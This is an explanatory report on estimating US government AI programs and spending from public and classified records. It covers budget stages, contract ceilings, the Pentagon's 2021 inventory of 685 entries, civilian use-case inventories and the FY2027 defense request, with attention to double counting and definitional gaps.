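# Measuring AI Progress and Investment from Public and Classified Program Data

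## What is counted, and what secrecy hides

Governments and companies leave incomplete public records of their work on artificial intelligence (AI). Agencies compile official inventories of their AI projects, legislatures publish budgets, procurement offices announce contracts, and companies file accounts and apply for permits to build data centers. Auditors, economists and policy researchers use these records to estimate how much an organization spends on AI and how fast its technology is improving. Few of the records were designed for that purpose, and all of them have gaps, sometimes because the law keeps information secret and sometimes because nobody wrote it down. Secrecy alone doesn't prove that the public inventories understate the true effort, though many people conclude that they must, and they may well be right.

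The basic unit here is the AI program, a funded effort by a government or company to develop, buy or use AI. Much of the evidence concerns the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the newer name as a secondary designation under an executive order, so a search for recent records should include both names.

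### Programs, money and capability

People use "AI effort" to mean the number of programs, the money spent on them, or the resulting progress in capability, which is what new systems can do that old ones could not. These can change quite independently of one another.

A hypothetical agency spends $100 million a year on ten AI projects, all aimed at finding vehicles in satellite photographs. Its best system finds 90 percent of them. The next year, the agency reports each project's software and data collection as separate entries, so its count of programs doubles to twenty. The budget is still $100 million and the system still finds 90 percent of the vehicles. A year later, the budget doubles because the agency buys a large stock of chips, but the program count stays at twenty.

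Contract counts can also fall sharply for purely administrative reasons. In August 2025 the US Army merged 75 contracts with Palantir, a data-analysis company, into one agreement. According to Washington Technology's *Palantir signs $10B enterprise agreement with Army* (2025), these were 15 prime contracts and 60 related ones. A count of contracts would have fallen steeply just as the Army gained the option to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over ten years.

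Capability also differs from the other two because it does not add up across programs. Ten programs that each build a mediocre image classifier do not together make a good one. Questions about capability are usually about the best system in existence, and for those, a single model that a company has built but not released can matter more than a hundred listed projects.

### The stages of public money

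A headline figure for government "spending" on AI may come from any of several budget stages, and the amounts at those stages can differ greatly for the same program.

In the United States, federal spending begins with the request, the amount the president asks Congress for. Congress can raise it, cut it or fund something else. It then enacts budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money. When an agency signs a contract or awards a grant, it creates an obligation, a legally binding promise to pay. The payment itself, called an outlay, comes last. A contract also has a ceiling, the most the government could pay if it used every option and placed every order.

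Here is how the figures might look for one invented program at the end of its first year.

| Figure | What it measures | Invented program |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What the president asks Congress for | $120 million |
| Enacted amount | What Congress allows the agency to commit | $100 million |
| Obligation | What the agency has promised to pay so far | $60 million |
| Payment | What has left the Treasury so far | $15 million |
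| Contract ceiling | The most the contract could pay over its whole life | $500 million |

All five figures are correct, and the largest is 33 times the smallest. Comparing one country's ceilings with another country's payments would mostly measure the difference between ceilings and payments.

The figures at each step can mislead. CBO, the budget office of Congress, distinguishes authorization acts, which set up or continue a program, from appropriation acts, which usually supply the money. A law may therefore authorize a sum for an AI program that Congress never provides. Congress can also cancel money it has already enacted, as it did with $9.4 billion in 2025, according to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026). The "enacted" figure for a current year is often provisional, because Congress has passed all its regular spending bills by the start of the fiscal year only three times since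 1977 and usually relies on a stopgap law until it does.

Spending also lags behind budget authority. Of the $8,346 billion in new budget authority that the president proposed for fiscal year 2027, the White House expects 22 percent to be spent only in later years, while 19 percent of the money paid out in 2027 would come from authority that Congress enacted earlier. These percentages cover the whole government, including benefits such as Social Security, which make up much of the budget and are paid almost at once. The lag should be longer for big purchases and construction projects, because agencies generally have to request enough in the first year to finish a usable part of the work, even if the bills arrive over several years.

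Contract ceilings cause the most trouble in reporting on AI. In June 2025 the Department of Defense announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI. The same notice listed $1,999,998, about one percent, as obligated at signing. Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) pointed out that many of the Pentagon's other large technology contracts run for years, in some cases a decade, and guarantee only a small percentage of the headline number. The rest depends on options that the department may never exercise. The U.S. Army said explicitly that the $10 billion in its Palantir agreement was the maximum potential value and did not commit it to spend anything.

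Even careful researchers end up combining contract ceilings, plans and enacted amounts. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center at New York University's law school, estimates that AI-related military programs for surveillance, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems may cost more than $75 billion. Its examples include a 2018 headset contract with Microsoft with a ceiling of $22 billion, about $9 billion planned for autonomous aircraft by 2029, and $25 billion enacted for a missile shield, most of which presumably isn't for AI. The study also reports that the Microsoft contract never produced an effective prototype and that the Army reassigned it to another company. The total gives a useful sense of scale, but it doesn't measure actual spending.

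The same mistake is easy to make with the raw data. Federal Spending Transparency, a documentation site for US spending data, lists separate fields for the money a transaction obligates, the contract's value with the options exercised so far, and its value with all options. A total of the last field includes options that may never be exercised.

### Why AI is hard to count

Suppose all the money were at the same stage. A researcher would still have to decide which of it is for AI.

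The Pentagon's 2018 strategy defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. Read literally, that includes route planners and spam filters, and people applying it will disagree about what counts. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, surveyed 39 organizations across the department. It found no consistent definition of AI and no consistent method of identifying or tracking it.

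A sharper definition of AI would only partly help, because AI is usually a component of something larger. Suppose a drone costs $10 million and navigates with $200,000 worth of machine-learning software. An analyst who classifies the whole drone as AI gets a figure fifty times that of one who counts only the software, and neither is unreasonable. Defense budgets seldom let analysts count the software alone. GAO reports that AI has no dedicated line item, the smallest budget entry with its own title and amount. The Defense Department's rules for reporting information technology spending also exempt technology inside weapon systems, on the ground that it can't be readily identified in the budget.

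The same figure can both overcount and undercount AI spending. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". Toh and Ayoub note that this covers much more than AI, including the drones and weapons themselves. It also leaves out AI used in other surveillance and weapons systems, maintenance forecasting, supply chains and office work. No one outside the department can say which error is larger, so the request is not a reliable minimum or maximum for military AI spending.

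Civilian statistics have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Measuring AI investment*, the OECD, an economic organization of mostly rich countries, treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and counts skills, data, computing hardware and organizational changes alongside research. Other published figures cover only research and development. The OECD also complains that reported totals mix actual spending with soft commitments and multi-year political plans, which is the problem of stages again.

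### Kinds of secrecy

Secrecy covers several arrangements, and they do different damage to an estimate.

The most familiar form of secrecy is classification, under which the government legally withholds information from people without a security clearance. Classification can cover any or all of a program's technical details, cost and purpose. US intelligence agencies, for instance, publish their total budget, called the topline, but keep its contents secret.

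Some classified work has a further layer of protection. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) provides for a special access program when the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary classified handling would not be enough, or when a statute requires it. The department's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) divides these programs into two types. The department admits that an acknowledged program exists but classifies its specifics. It does not disclose that an unacknowledged program exists, and the Federation of American Scientists describes that existence as itself classified. The Secretary of Defense may also waive the standard reports to Congress for selected unacknowledged programs. On each defense or intelligence committee with jurisdiction, normally only the chair, the senior member of the other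 party, the staff directors and one security manager have access to a waived program.

Whether a classified program is acknowledged makes a large difference to measurement. Researchers can at least tell that data is missing for an acknowledged program, whose name may appear without an amount, but they may have no sign that anything is missing when a program is unacknowledged.

The number of special access programs involving AI would be hard to use even if it leaked, because it could be higher or lower than the number of projects they protect. Department of Defense rules define a special access program as a set of security measures, and the department arranges these sets in tiers. Every tier counts as a program, including some that exist only to organize the ones below, which can raise the count. Several parts of the department can also use one program to protect similar work, which can lower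 it.

The US government also restricts a good deal of unclassified material under the label "controlled unclassified information". The report on the Pentagon's 2021 AI inventory, which had 685 entries, carried that label, and GAO could publish only a trimmed version of its audit. The public version gives the number of entries but omits the definitions the department used to decide what to list, so the number is much less informative than it looks.

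Companies can also treat how they built a system, how well it performs or what it cost as a trade secret, without any security classification. Toh and Ayoub suggest that the Pentagon itself may lack the data to check the performance of many military AI systems because they are proprietary. In that case, a security clearance would not give access to the data, since the government would not have it.

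### From a partial record to a total

The share of the true total that a source captures is its coverage. If the source contains no errors, then

true total = observed total ÷ coverage.

Suppose a public inventory lists 400 AI projects. If it captures 80 percent of them, the true number is 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500. At 50 percent it is 800, and at 10 percent it is 4,000. The estimate depends almost entirely on the coverage, which secrecy makes the hardest number to find. The Pentagon's 2021 inventory left out all classified activities, and GAO reported that the number missing could not be estimated.

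When coverage is unknown, a count gives only a lower bound on the true total. A list with 400 correct entries shows that there are at least 400 projects, but it sets no upper limit. A researcher who says "probably thousands" is using a coverage figure that didn't come from the list and should say where it came from.

The lower bound also rests on those 400 entries being correct. Some may describe ordinary software, some may describe canceled projects, and some may be double counting, which means adding the same project or money to a total more than once. Allowing for this, the relation becomes

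true total = listed entries − false or repeated entries + missing entries.

If a public list has 400 entries and 100 are false or repeated, it contains 300 real projects. If 40 secret projects are missing, the true total is 340, so the list overstates the effort. It understates the effort only if more than 100 projects are missing; with 200 missing, for example, the true total is 500. The common claim that unclassified lists understate the effort therefore requires a reason to think that missing projects outnumber false and repeated entries, not just proof that secret programs exist.

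Money is even easier to double-count than projects. The *Federal Spending Guide* (2023), written for users of the government's public spending website, explains that the winner of a prime award can pass part of the work to another organization through a sub-award. Adding prime awards and sub-awards together counts the sub-awarded dollars twice. Agencies also reduce earlier obligations, for example when a project costs less than expected, so a total that omits these reductions will be too high.

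Coverage of one quantity is a poor guide to coverage of another. Suppose the list of 400 projects is accurate and only 100 others are secret, so the list covers 80 percent of projects. If each listed project costs $1 million and each secret one costs $10 million, the public record covers $400 million of $1,400 million, or 29 percent of the money. If the secret projects were small studies costing $100,000 each, it would cover 98 percent.

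Growth rates have a similar weakness. If an inventory goes from 400 entries to 600 in a year, the number of projects may have grown by 50 percent. It could equally have stayed at 800 while coverage rose from 50 to 75 percent, because more offices answered the questionnaire or old work was declassified. Only the reporting rules and the names of the offices that replied could help a researcher tell which had happened.

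## Government lists of AI projects

The United States has produced two main kinds of official AI inventory. The Pentagon compiled its first formal list mostly by searching its budget documents for AI. Civilian agencies report each application of AI, or "use case," whatever its size or cost. The two lists count different things, and each has grown or seemed to grow for reasons other than new AI projects.

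### How the Pentagon reached 685

In December 2020 Congress gave the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Defense Department's central AI office, 120 days to list all the department's AI activities. Lawmakers worried that the department and the military services were running many AI programs with little coordination. They asked for each program's place in the budget, its current and planned funding, the companies or universities involved, and the part of the military that would take over the finished technology.

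The center started work in January 2021 and delivered a list in April. According to GAO, the center found entries by analyzing unclassified budget documents for research and development and for procurement, the account that pays for buying and modifying weapons and equipment. It also took 135 of the 685 entries from the AI projects that defense organizations already had to report for the information technology budget.

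| Part of the department | Research and development | Procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force, including Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other defense organizations | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| Total | 602 | 83 | 685 |

The Army has almost three times as many entries as the Air Force, but it doesn't necessarily do three times as much AI work. The entries are budget accounts in which the center found some AI, rather than individual projects. GAO describes them as "project and line item accounts that include AI-related activities". A service that divides its budget more finely will tend to have more of them.

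GAO's review of AI in weapon systems, published a month earlier, calls the same 685 entries "AI projects", and most later writing has used the same term. Several examples in that review show how poorly budget accounts can match projects. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, had awarded 26 projects by May 2021 under a single program for exploring new AI ideas. A budget search might find one account for that program, or none with a recognizable title.

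A single project can also draw money from more than one account. The Army's Scarlet Dragon system, which uses AI to recognize targets, got roughly 70 percent of its money from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyze drone video, and the rest from an Army radio program. Someone counting accounts could record Scarlet Dragon twice, or miss it because neither account carries its name. Other projects are finished quickly. An Air Force laboratory took 35 days to develop Artuu, an AI system that searched for enemy launchers from aboard a U-2 spy plane during a simulated mission. Work that quick is unlikely to have its own budget line.

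So even a flawless search that found 685 accounts would not have shown that there were 685 projects. There could be more or fewer, and the public material doesn't show which.

### Core AI, AI-enabled and AI-enabling

The center sorted the entries into three categories: core AI, AI-enabled and AI-enabling. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, had recommended these categories. GAO's public report omits their definitions, among other details.

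The names suggest what each category covers, although this reading is a guess. Core AI would be work on the technology itself, such as a new method for training a model. An AI-enabled project would build something that uses AI, such as a drone that recognizes vehicles. An AI-enabling project would supply what AI needs, such as labeled images or computing power.

The split matters to anyone using the total. Suppose 100 of the 685 entries were core AI, 350 were AI-enabled and 235 were AI-enabling. A researcher studying advances in AI technology would use 100, one studying how widely the military was adding AI to its equipment would use 350, and one studying the whole supporting effort would use all 685. GAO's public reports don't give the real split, so outsiders can't make that choice.

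A civilian comparison shows what the public version could have looked like. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research on information technology, separates "core AI" research, where AI is the main emphasis, from an "AI crosscut" of research whose main emphasis is elsewhere. Its definitions are public, and readers can decide whether to include the second group. But these definitions are not the Pentagon's and apply only to research money, so they are not a sound way to fill in the missing split.

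### What the list left out

The 2021 inventory of Pentagon AI work left out classified activities and everything funded through operations and maintenance, the part of the defense budget that pays for current operations, equipment upkeep and civilian salaries. It therefore omitted the overall operating budget of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which compiled the inventory.

The stated reason for both omissions was the format of the files. The center used software to search the budget documents, and GAO reports that the documents for classified programs and for operations and maintenance had not been fully converted into a machine-readable form. Operations and maintenance work isn't secret as a category, so a person with enough time could have found some of the missing entries.

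The center's officials expected to identify more projects once they could search these documents, but they couldn't estimate how many. They should have been able to make a rough estimate for the unclassified part without converting every file, by having staff read a random sample of the operations and maintenance documents, count the AI projects in it and scale up. The estimate would still have left out classified projects, but it would have separated the effect of secrecy from the effect of unreadable files.

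The missing account also distorts the picture of how mature military AI was. About 88 percent of the entries came from research and development budgets, which GAO notes is consistent with officials' statements that most of the department's AI was still in development. The officials may well have been right, but the list could hardly have shown anything else, because it excluded the account that pays for running systems after the military has developed and bought them. A finished tool that analysts used every day might have dropped off the list once its funding moved to that account.

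Congress had asked for funding, but the center could not supply a total because AI had no separate line item. The list therefore gives every account the same weight, so a large project looks the same as a study by three people. GAO describes two efforts whose size would not show on such a list. The defense authorization act for 2021 provided $250 million for Project Maven, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center committed about $50 million that year to Smart Sensor, a system that identifies threats from aboard a drone.

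The documents also often omitted the AI's purpose. The department could not divide the entries between combat, logistics and other uses, so the list gave Congress little of the overview it wanted.

GAO could still use the inventory to link AI projects to weapons. It compared the entries' titles with the names of the Pentagon's 88 major weapon systems, its most expensive acquisition programs, and found that 17 had clearly identified AI projects. These included the MQ-9 drone and the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a kind of armored truck. The true number is probably higher, since matching titles would miss a project whose title didn't name the weapon. Most of the 685 entries did not yet belong to any particular system, though many could eventually serve several. GAO judged the data reliable enough to show how entries divided between research and procurement and which weapons they were linked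 to, but it did not endorse 685 as the number of military AI projects.

### A plan in place of a new count

The center planned a second phase that would add classified work, operations and maintenance, and funding. It was building a database for this phase, with the basic functions due in December 2021 and the remaining congressional requirements due by August 2022. Staff would then refine the database over two or three years.

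GAO was not convinced by the schedule because the contractor's roadmap stopped at December 2021, gave delivery dates but not the time each task would take, and did not cover everything needed to complete the inventory. The official in charge had already warned of problems that could leave the next submission to Congress incomplete. GAO recommended a plan with all the requirements, activities and milestones.

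GAO has closed that recommendation as implemented, which could be misread as meaning that the Pentagon has finished capturing its AI investments. After an executive order on AI in October 2023, the White House budget office asked the Pentagon for a plan to capture them. The Pentagon's response included a high-level roadmap with task durations and completion dates, and GAO decided that this met the intent of its recommendation.

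GAO closed the recommendation after receiving the plan it had asked for. Its explanation includes no new project count and no statement that the Pentagon had added the missing categories, so the closure is not evidence of a complete inventory.

The definitions were also taking time. In September 2023, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose office had absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, issued a common vocabulary for data and AI, which led GAO to close a separate recommendation. But in an evaluation of the Chief Digital and AI Office, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) found that a directive defining the office's responsibilities, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. The inspector general said it would keep a recommendation open until the directive and a related instruction were published and included "key foundational AI terminology".

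In July 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General began checking the status of open recommendations from that evaluation and several others. The slow progress affects measurement. If the Pentagon eventually publishes a new total, comparing it with 685 will require knowing whether offices applied the same definition of AI both times, because a broader definition could raise the count without any new projects.

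### Where "more than 800" comes from

In September 2023, The Intercept's *Pentagon's Budget Is So Bloated That It Needs an AI Program* reported that the Pentagon was "currently funding" 686 AI projects, not including classified work, and credited the National Academy of Sciences. This figure is so close to the 685 in the April 2021 inventory that it probably comes from there, perhaps with a small difference in counting. If so, it was more than two years old and doesn't show that the list had grown.

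Klippenstein's later newsletter post, *The U.S. Military Bets Big on Artificial Intelligence*, cites his Intercept article but gives the figure as 868, apparently because the sixes and eights were swapped. The subheading rounds this to "over 800".

Two months later an Associated Press story, which Newsday carried, reported more than 800 unclassified AI projects in the Pentagon's portfolio without giving a source for the number. The reporter may have obtained a newer count from the department, which would mean the list had grown, or the number could have come from the mistaken 868. No direct evidence supports the second explanation, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat 800 as a second official measurement.

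Repetition has since made the figure look better supported than it is. Toh and Ayoub also report more than 800 projects as of 2023, but they cite the Associated Press story, so the two publications provide only one piece of evidence. Their study describes the military's AI inventories as secret, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

No public evidence shows that the figure of 800 appears in an official document, or that its compilers used the same sources and definitions as those behind the figure of 685. If both were true, the increase would be about 17 percent over two and a half years, which would be slow growth for a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

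The older number still appears in news coverage. In 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing the Congressional Research Service, reported that the Pentagon "now oversees" more than 685 AI projects tied to weapon systems, but GAO had found that most of the 685 were not yet tied to specific systems. A reader in 2026 could find one article that gives more than 685 projects and another that gives more than 800, and wrongly conclude that the military had cut back.

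The government does not appear to have published a later total with a documented method. The January 2026 AI strategy from the Department of War (2026) names seven priority projects and puts further initiatives in a classified annex. The department's leaders chose those seven, so they can't be compared with the results of a search of the whole budget.

Officials have lately preferred to count users. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025. The number had grown sharply by the following June, although it was still less than half of the department's employees. A user count is better evidence of adoption than a project count, but it doesn't show how many projects exist, because one chatbot available to everyone could add hundreds of thousands of users and only one entry to an inventory.

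### The civilian inventories

Civilian agencies have published lists of their AI use cases under a 2020 executive order, and the White House budget office combines them. These lists are much more open than the Pentagon's, since anyone can read the individual entries. They don't cover the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies, so a "federal" total based on them leaves out what may be the largest part of the government's AI work.

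The combined list had about 700 entries in 2023 and 3,611 in 2025, roughly a fivefold increase. For 2024 there are two totals in use, 1,757 and 2,133, and the choice between them changes the latest growth rate considerably:

(3,611 − 1,757) ÷ 1,757 = 105.5 percent

(3,611 − 2,133) ÷ 2,133 = 69.3 percent

The first result supports a headline about federal AI use doubling in a year, and the second doesn't. Both calculations are correct.

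The two 2024 figures appear to come from earlier and later versions of the same inventory. The budget office released a combined list of 1,757 entries in December 2024, and a later version, with additional and updated agency submissions, had 2,133. The revision added 376 entries, or 21 percent, in far too little time for agencies to have adopted that much new AI, so most of those uses must have existed already.

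The later figure is the better baseline if the 2025 total is also complete. If the 3,611 will grow as late reports arrive, comparing it with 2,133 understates the increase, and comparing the two first releases may be fairer. Researchers should use the same version for both years, because comparing an early count with a late one partly measures how promptly agencies reported.

### Errors in the entries

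Individual entries can also be wrong. In a December 2023 audit, GAO examined the inventories of 20 civilian agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Some entries lacked required information, such as the project's stage of development. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. A researcher has to subtract such false entries before calling a count a lower bound.

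The same audit found about 1,200 current and planned uses, well above the 700 or so in the combined public list for 2023. NASA reported 390 of them, almost a third, so a change in how it interprets the instructions can move the government-wide total by hundreds. A jump in NASA's count may mean that its engineers have adopted more AI, or that the agency has begun to list research software it previously left out. Recalculating the growth rate without NASA quickly shows how much the rate depends on that agency.

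Agencies report the stage of each use, and some are marked "retired", so the number of rows includes software that nobody runs any more. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 list were retired, leaving about 3,250. An analyst who removed retired entries from the 2025 list but not from the 2024 list would get growth of 52 percent instead of 69. Planned uses need the same care, because an agency may abandon them before anyone benefits.

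### Adoption or better reporting?

Some of the growth is almost certainly real. The best public evidence comes from a 2025 GAO report that followed 11 agencies. Their reported AI uses rose 94 percent, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Over the same period, the government-wide total rose roughly 205 percent, from about 700 to 2,133.

The 11 agencies are not a random sample, and the others may have started from a lower base and grown faster. Still, the gap suggests that much of the government-wide increase came from agencies that had reported little or nothing before. Some of them will have been new to AI, while others were presumably already using it but were new to reporting it.

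GAO's figures for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, are stronger evidence of adoption. Reported uses at the 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 just as these tools were becoming widely available at work. This increase accounts for 46 percent of the 539 additional entries. Better record-keeping probably contributed, but agencies are unlikely to have been running hundreds of such systems in 2023 without reporting them.

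No comparable breakdown settles the question for 2025. Although 69 percent is a reasonable estimate of growth in reported uses between fairly complete lists, it is a poor estimate of growth in AI use. Actual use could have grown more slowly if agencies were still adding old systems to their lists. It could also have grown faster, because a single use case can cover any number of users. An agency that extends a chatbot from 100 employees to 50,000 may still report one entry.

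A researcher could compare the two years more accurately by using the published files instead of the totals. This would involve keeping only agencies that reported in both years, removing entries that are retired or only planned, and matching the rest by name and description to see which were in the earlier list. For unmatched entries, a start date, where the agency gives one, would distinguish a system launched in 2025 from an older one reported for the first time. Outsiders can't do any of this with the Pentagon's secret lists, and adding the Pentagon's 685 budget accounts from 2021 to the 3,611 civilian use cases from 2025 would produce a meaningless total.

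## AI spending in published budgets

Inventories count AI work but mostly omit its cost. Budgets list amounts to the nearest thousand dollars, but they divide the money by office and type of purchase, and AI spending is spread across these categories. To calculate a total, an analyst must first identify which spending is for AI, and the choice of method can change the total more than several years of actual growth would.

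### Finding AI in a budget

The simplest method is to add up the line items with AI in their titles. Every item has a published amount, so anyone can repeat the sum. The total misses AI that agencies buy under a general heading, and it includes everything in any item whose title mentions AI, such as buildings and salaries.

An analyst can search more widely by looking for keywords such as "machine learning" in the justification documents, where agencies explain what each item would pay for. This finds AI inside larger programs. But agencies often mention AI without giving its share of the money, so the analyst has to count all of the item, none of it, or a guessed fraction. Agencies presumably also mention AI more often when it is in fashion, which would raise a keyword total even if they bought the same things as before.

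Officials also define categories, such as "autonomous systems", and announce a total for each. They know the programs better than outsiders do and can count part of a line item when only that part belongs in the category. But outsiders often can't tell which items a total includes. The Congressional Research Service left one such category, $13.5 billion for defenses against hypersonic weapons, out of its tables because it could not fully identify the line items included.

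The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) covers $350 billion of the Pentagon's request for that year. It is a good test of these methods because it prints program titles, descriptions and line items together. The total for AI depends on which of these the analyst uses.

| Method | What it finds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" in line item titles | One line for computing equipment | $4.2 billion |
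| The same words in program titles | All the computing money and two smaller AI programs | $48.9 billion |
| The same words in program titles or descriptions | The above and an investment fund | $49.9 billion |
| The official category, "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" | The AI programs and drones, without the fund | $102.5 billion |

The line item search misses large amounts of AI spending. The department put $29.5 billion of AI computing under "Major Equipment, OSD" (the Office of the Secretary of Defense) and another $12.3 billion under the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks. Searching the descriptions includes too much. It brings in a $1.0 billion fund because AI hardware appears in a long list of the fund's possible investments, along with critical minerals and energy.

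Searching the line item titles for the letters "AI" would also find $576 million for "AI2", which stands for Acquisition Integration and Interoperability. For this document, $48.9 billion is the most sensible of the four totals, although it leaves out any AI inside the drones.

### The Pentagon's figures from 2021 to 2027

Four Pentagon requests come up often in discussions of military AI spending.

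| Fiscal year | Request | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $841 million | AI development, including the central AI office |
| 2022 | $874 million | The same |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems, including the vehicles |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control, including data centers |

Anyone who plotted these amounts would find that Pentagon AI spending had grown about 70-fold in six years. The definitions don't support that.

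The first two figures can be compared, and they show a rise of 4 percent. GAO describes the $874 million as part of a $14.7 billion request for science and technology. An official at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center told GAO that both years' figures included the center's operating budget and some, but not all, of the department's other AI investments. The center's own budget rose from $89 million in 2019 to $278.2 million in 2021, so an analyst who used it as a proxy for the whole department would have reported that AI spending tripled in two years.

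A figure of about $1.8 billion for the mid-2020s also circulates, but it is best treated as unconfirmed. Without a definition, readers can't tell whether it continues the earlier figures or measures something broader, so it can't fill the gap between 2022 and 2026.

The 2026 figure is mostly for vehicles. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) gives it as $13.4 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems". A remotely operated drone has a human pilot and may use no AI at all. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) breaks the money down as follows:

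| Part | Amount |
|---|---|
| Aerial drones | $9.4 billion |
| Maritime autonomous platforms | $1.7 billion |
| Software and integration across types of vehicle | $1.2 billion |
| Underwater systems | $734 million |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million |
| AI and automation technologies | $200 million |

The parts add up to $13.4 billion only if the last $200 million is included, although the magazine introduces it as if it were extra. So about 1.5 percent of the total was for AI specifically. That surely underestimates the category's AI spending, since some of the $1.2 billion for software must pay for AI, as must part of the price of some drones. Software, integration and AI together come to $1.4 billion, about a tenth of the total, and the four kinds of vehicle make up the rest.

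Using only the $200 million would mean that AI spending had fallen by more than three quarters from the $874 million for 2022, which is no more believable than the 70-fold rise.

The 2027 figure again covers a different range of spending. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the systems that let the military services share data and direct operations together. Computing accounts for $46 billion of this. The other $12.5 billion includes the Maven Smart System and a network for coordinating strikes, and nobody has published how much of it is for AI rather than ordinary communications.

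The computing and the main drone program alone add up to $99.6 billion, so the $58.5 billion can include hardly any of the drone money. Comparing $13.4 billion in 2026 with $58.5 billion in 2027 therefore compares drones with data centers. MeriTalk gives a separate 2027 figure of $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, the same label as the $13.4 billion. This is a better comparison and would be a fourfold increase in one year, but it compares drone budgets.

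The figures may also cover different periods. MeriTalk calls the computing program a multi-year effort, and the Department of War calls its drone program a "multi-year investment". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's budget chief said the department sought this kind of funding partly for "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds". If the $46 billion were meant to last five years, for example, the amount to compare with an annual budget would be $9.2 billion.

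### Inside the 2027 request

The category's $102.5 billion total consists of $53.6 billion for drones, $46.0 billion for AI computing, $2.4 billion for a classified AI program and $0.5 billion for "pace-setting projects".

Most of the drone money would go to things other than AI or drones. The department wanted $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed vehicles and encourage manufacturers to build more. It also wanted $14.4 billion for defending against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics (including leased sites and thousands of container platforms), and $4.3 billion for training, staff and exercises.

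The remaining $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", meaning the software, controls and interfaces that let many drones work together. This is the part closest to AI, and it is about 8 percent of the drone program. The comparable share in 2026 was about 10 percent. Around a tenth is therefore a better first guess at the software share of a Pentagon drone budget than the whole amount, though it is based on only two years of data and the categories don't match exactly.

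The $0.5 billion for pace-setting projects, which the department singled out in its January 2026 AI strategy, would pay for AI in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. It is by far the smallest of the unclassified amounts and the closest to what most people would call an AI project. Its budget title includes the phrase "additional resources", so these projects probably have other funding.

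News reports gave three prices for the computing program: $46.0 billion, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion. All three are in the department's tables, and the smaller two are parts of the largest.

| Who would receive the money | Account | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Procurement | $29.5 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
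| Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement | $4.2 billion |
| Total | | $46.0 billion |

The first row is the "AI Arsenal" described in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. It would pay for data centers secure enough for highly classified intelligence, and for the first chips and supercomputers to go in them. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* takes its $4.2 billion figure from the list of procurement line items. That is the only line item with the program's name, so someone reading the list would naturally take it for the whole program. A researcher who added the three published figures would get $79.7 billion, counting $33.7 billion twice.

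DefenseScoop reports that the AI Arsenal money would help set up a new National Security Investment Fund. However, the department's table lists the fund as a separate $1.0 billion within the same line item. That line item therefore holds $30.5 billion of this funding, of which $29.5 billion is for AI.

The $12.3 billion is in the operation and maintenance account, which the Pentagon's 2021 inventory left out. A researcher who repeated the inventory's method in 2027 would search only research and procurement documents and miss more than a quarter of the largest AI program in the budget, even though none of the missed funding is secret.

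Defence Blog points out that the $4.2 billion line had no money in 2025 or 2026. But the Pentagon was already spending money on AI computing. The Department of War justifies the program by complaining about the "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of chips it has been buying as needs arose, and those purchases must have been funded from other line items. Some of the apparent growth from zero would therefore be old spending under a new title, although $46 billion is so large that most of it is probably new.

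The department stresses government ownership of Sovereign AI Infrastructure, but the program's description also provides for some computing that contractors would own and operate. An analyst who wants to count only government-owned capacity would have to subtract the contractors' share, which the department hasn't published.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

Congress pays for most defense programs with discretionary money, which it provides in annual appropriations acts. The Pentagon requested the AI computing money, and nearly all the drone money, as mandatory funding, which Congress provides in other laws. The plan was to use reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. So the $46.0 billion depended on a second bill, which Congress might not pass even if it approved the full regular request.

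The regular bills went ahead without the $29.5 billion requested for the AI Arsenal. The Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed the president's discretionary request, which included none of that money. A Congressional Research Service table of the committees' decisions as of August lists the $29.5 billion as a mandatory request and leaves every committee column blank. The drone group, by contrast, also had $1.0 billion in the discretionary request, and all three committees that had acted by then supported that amount.

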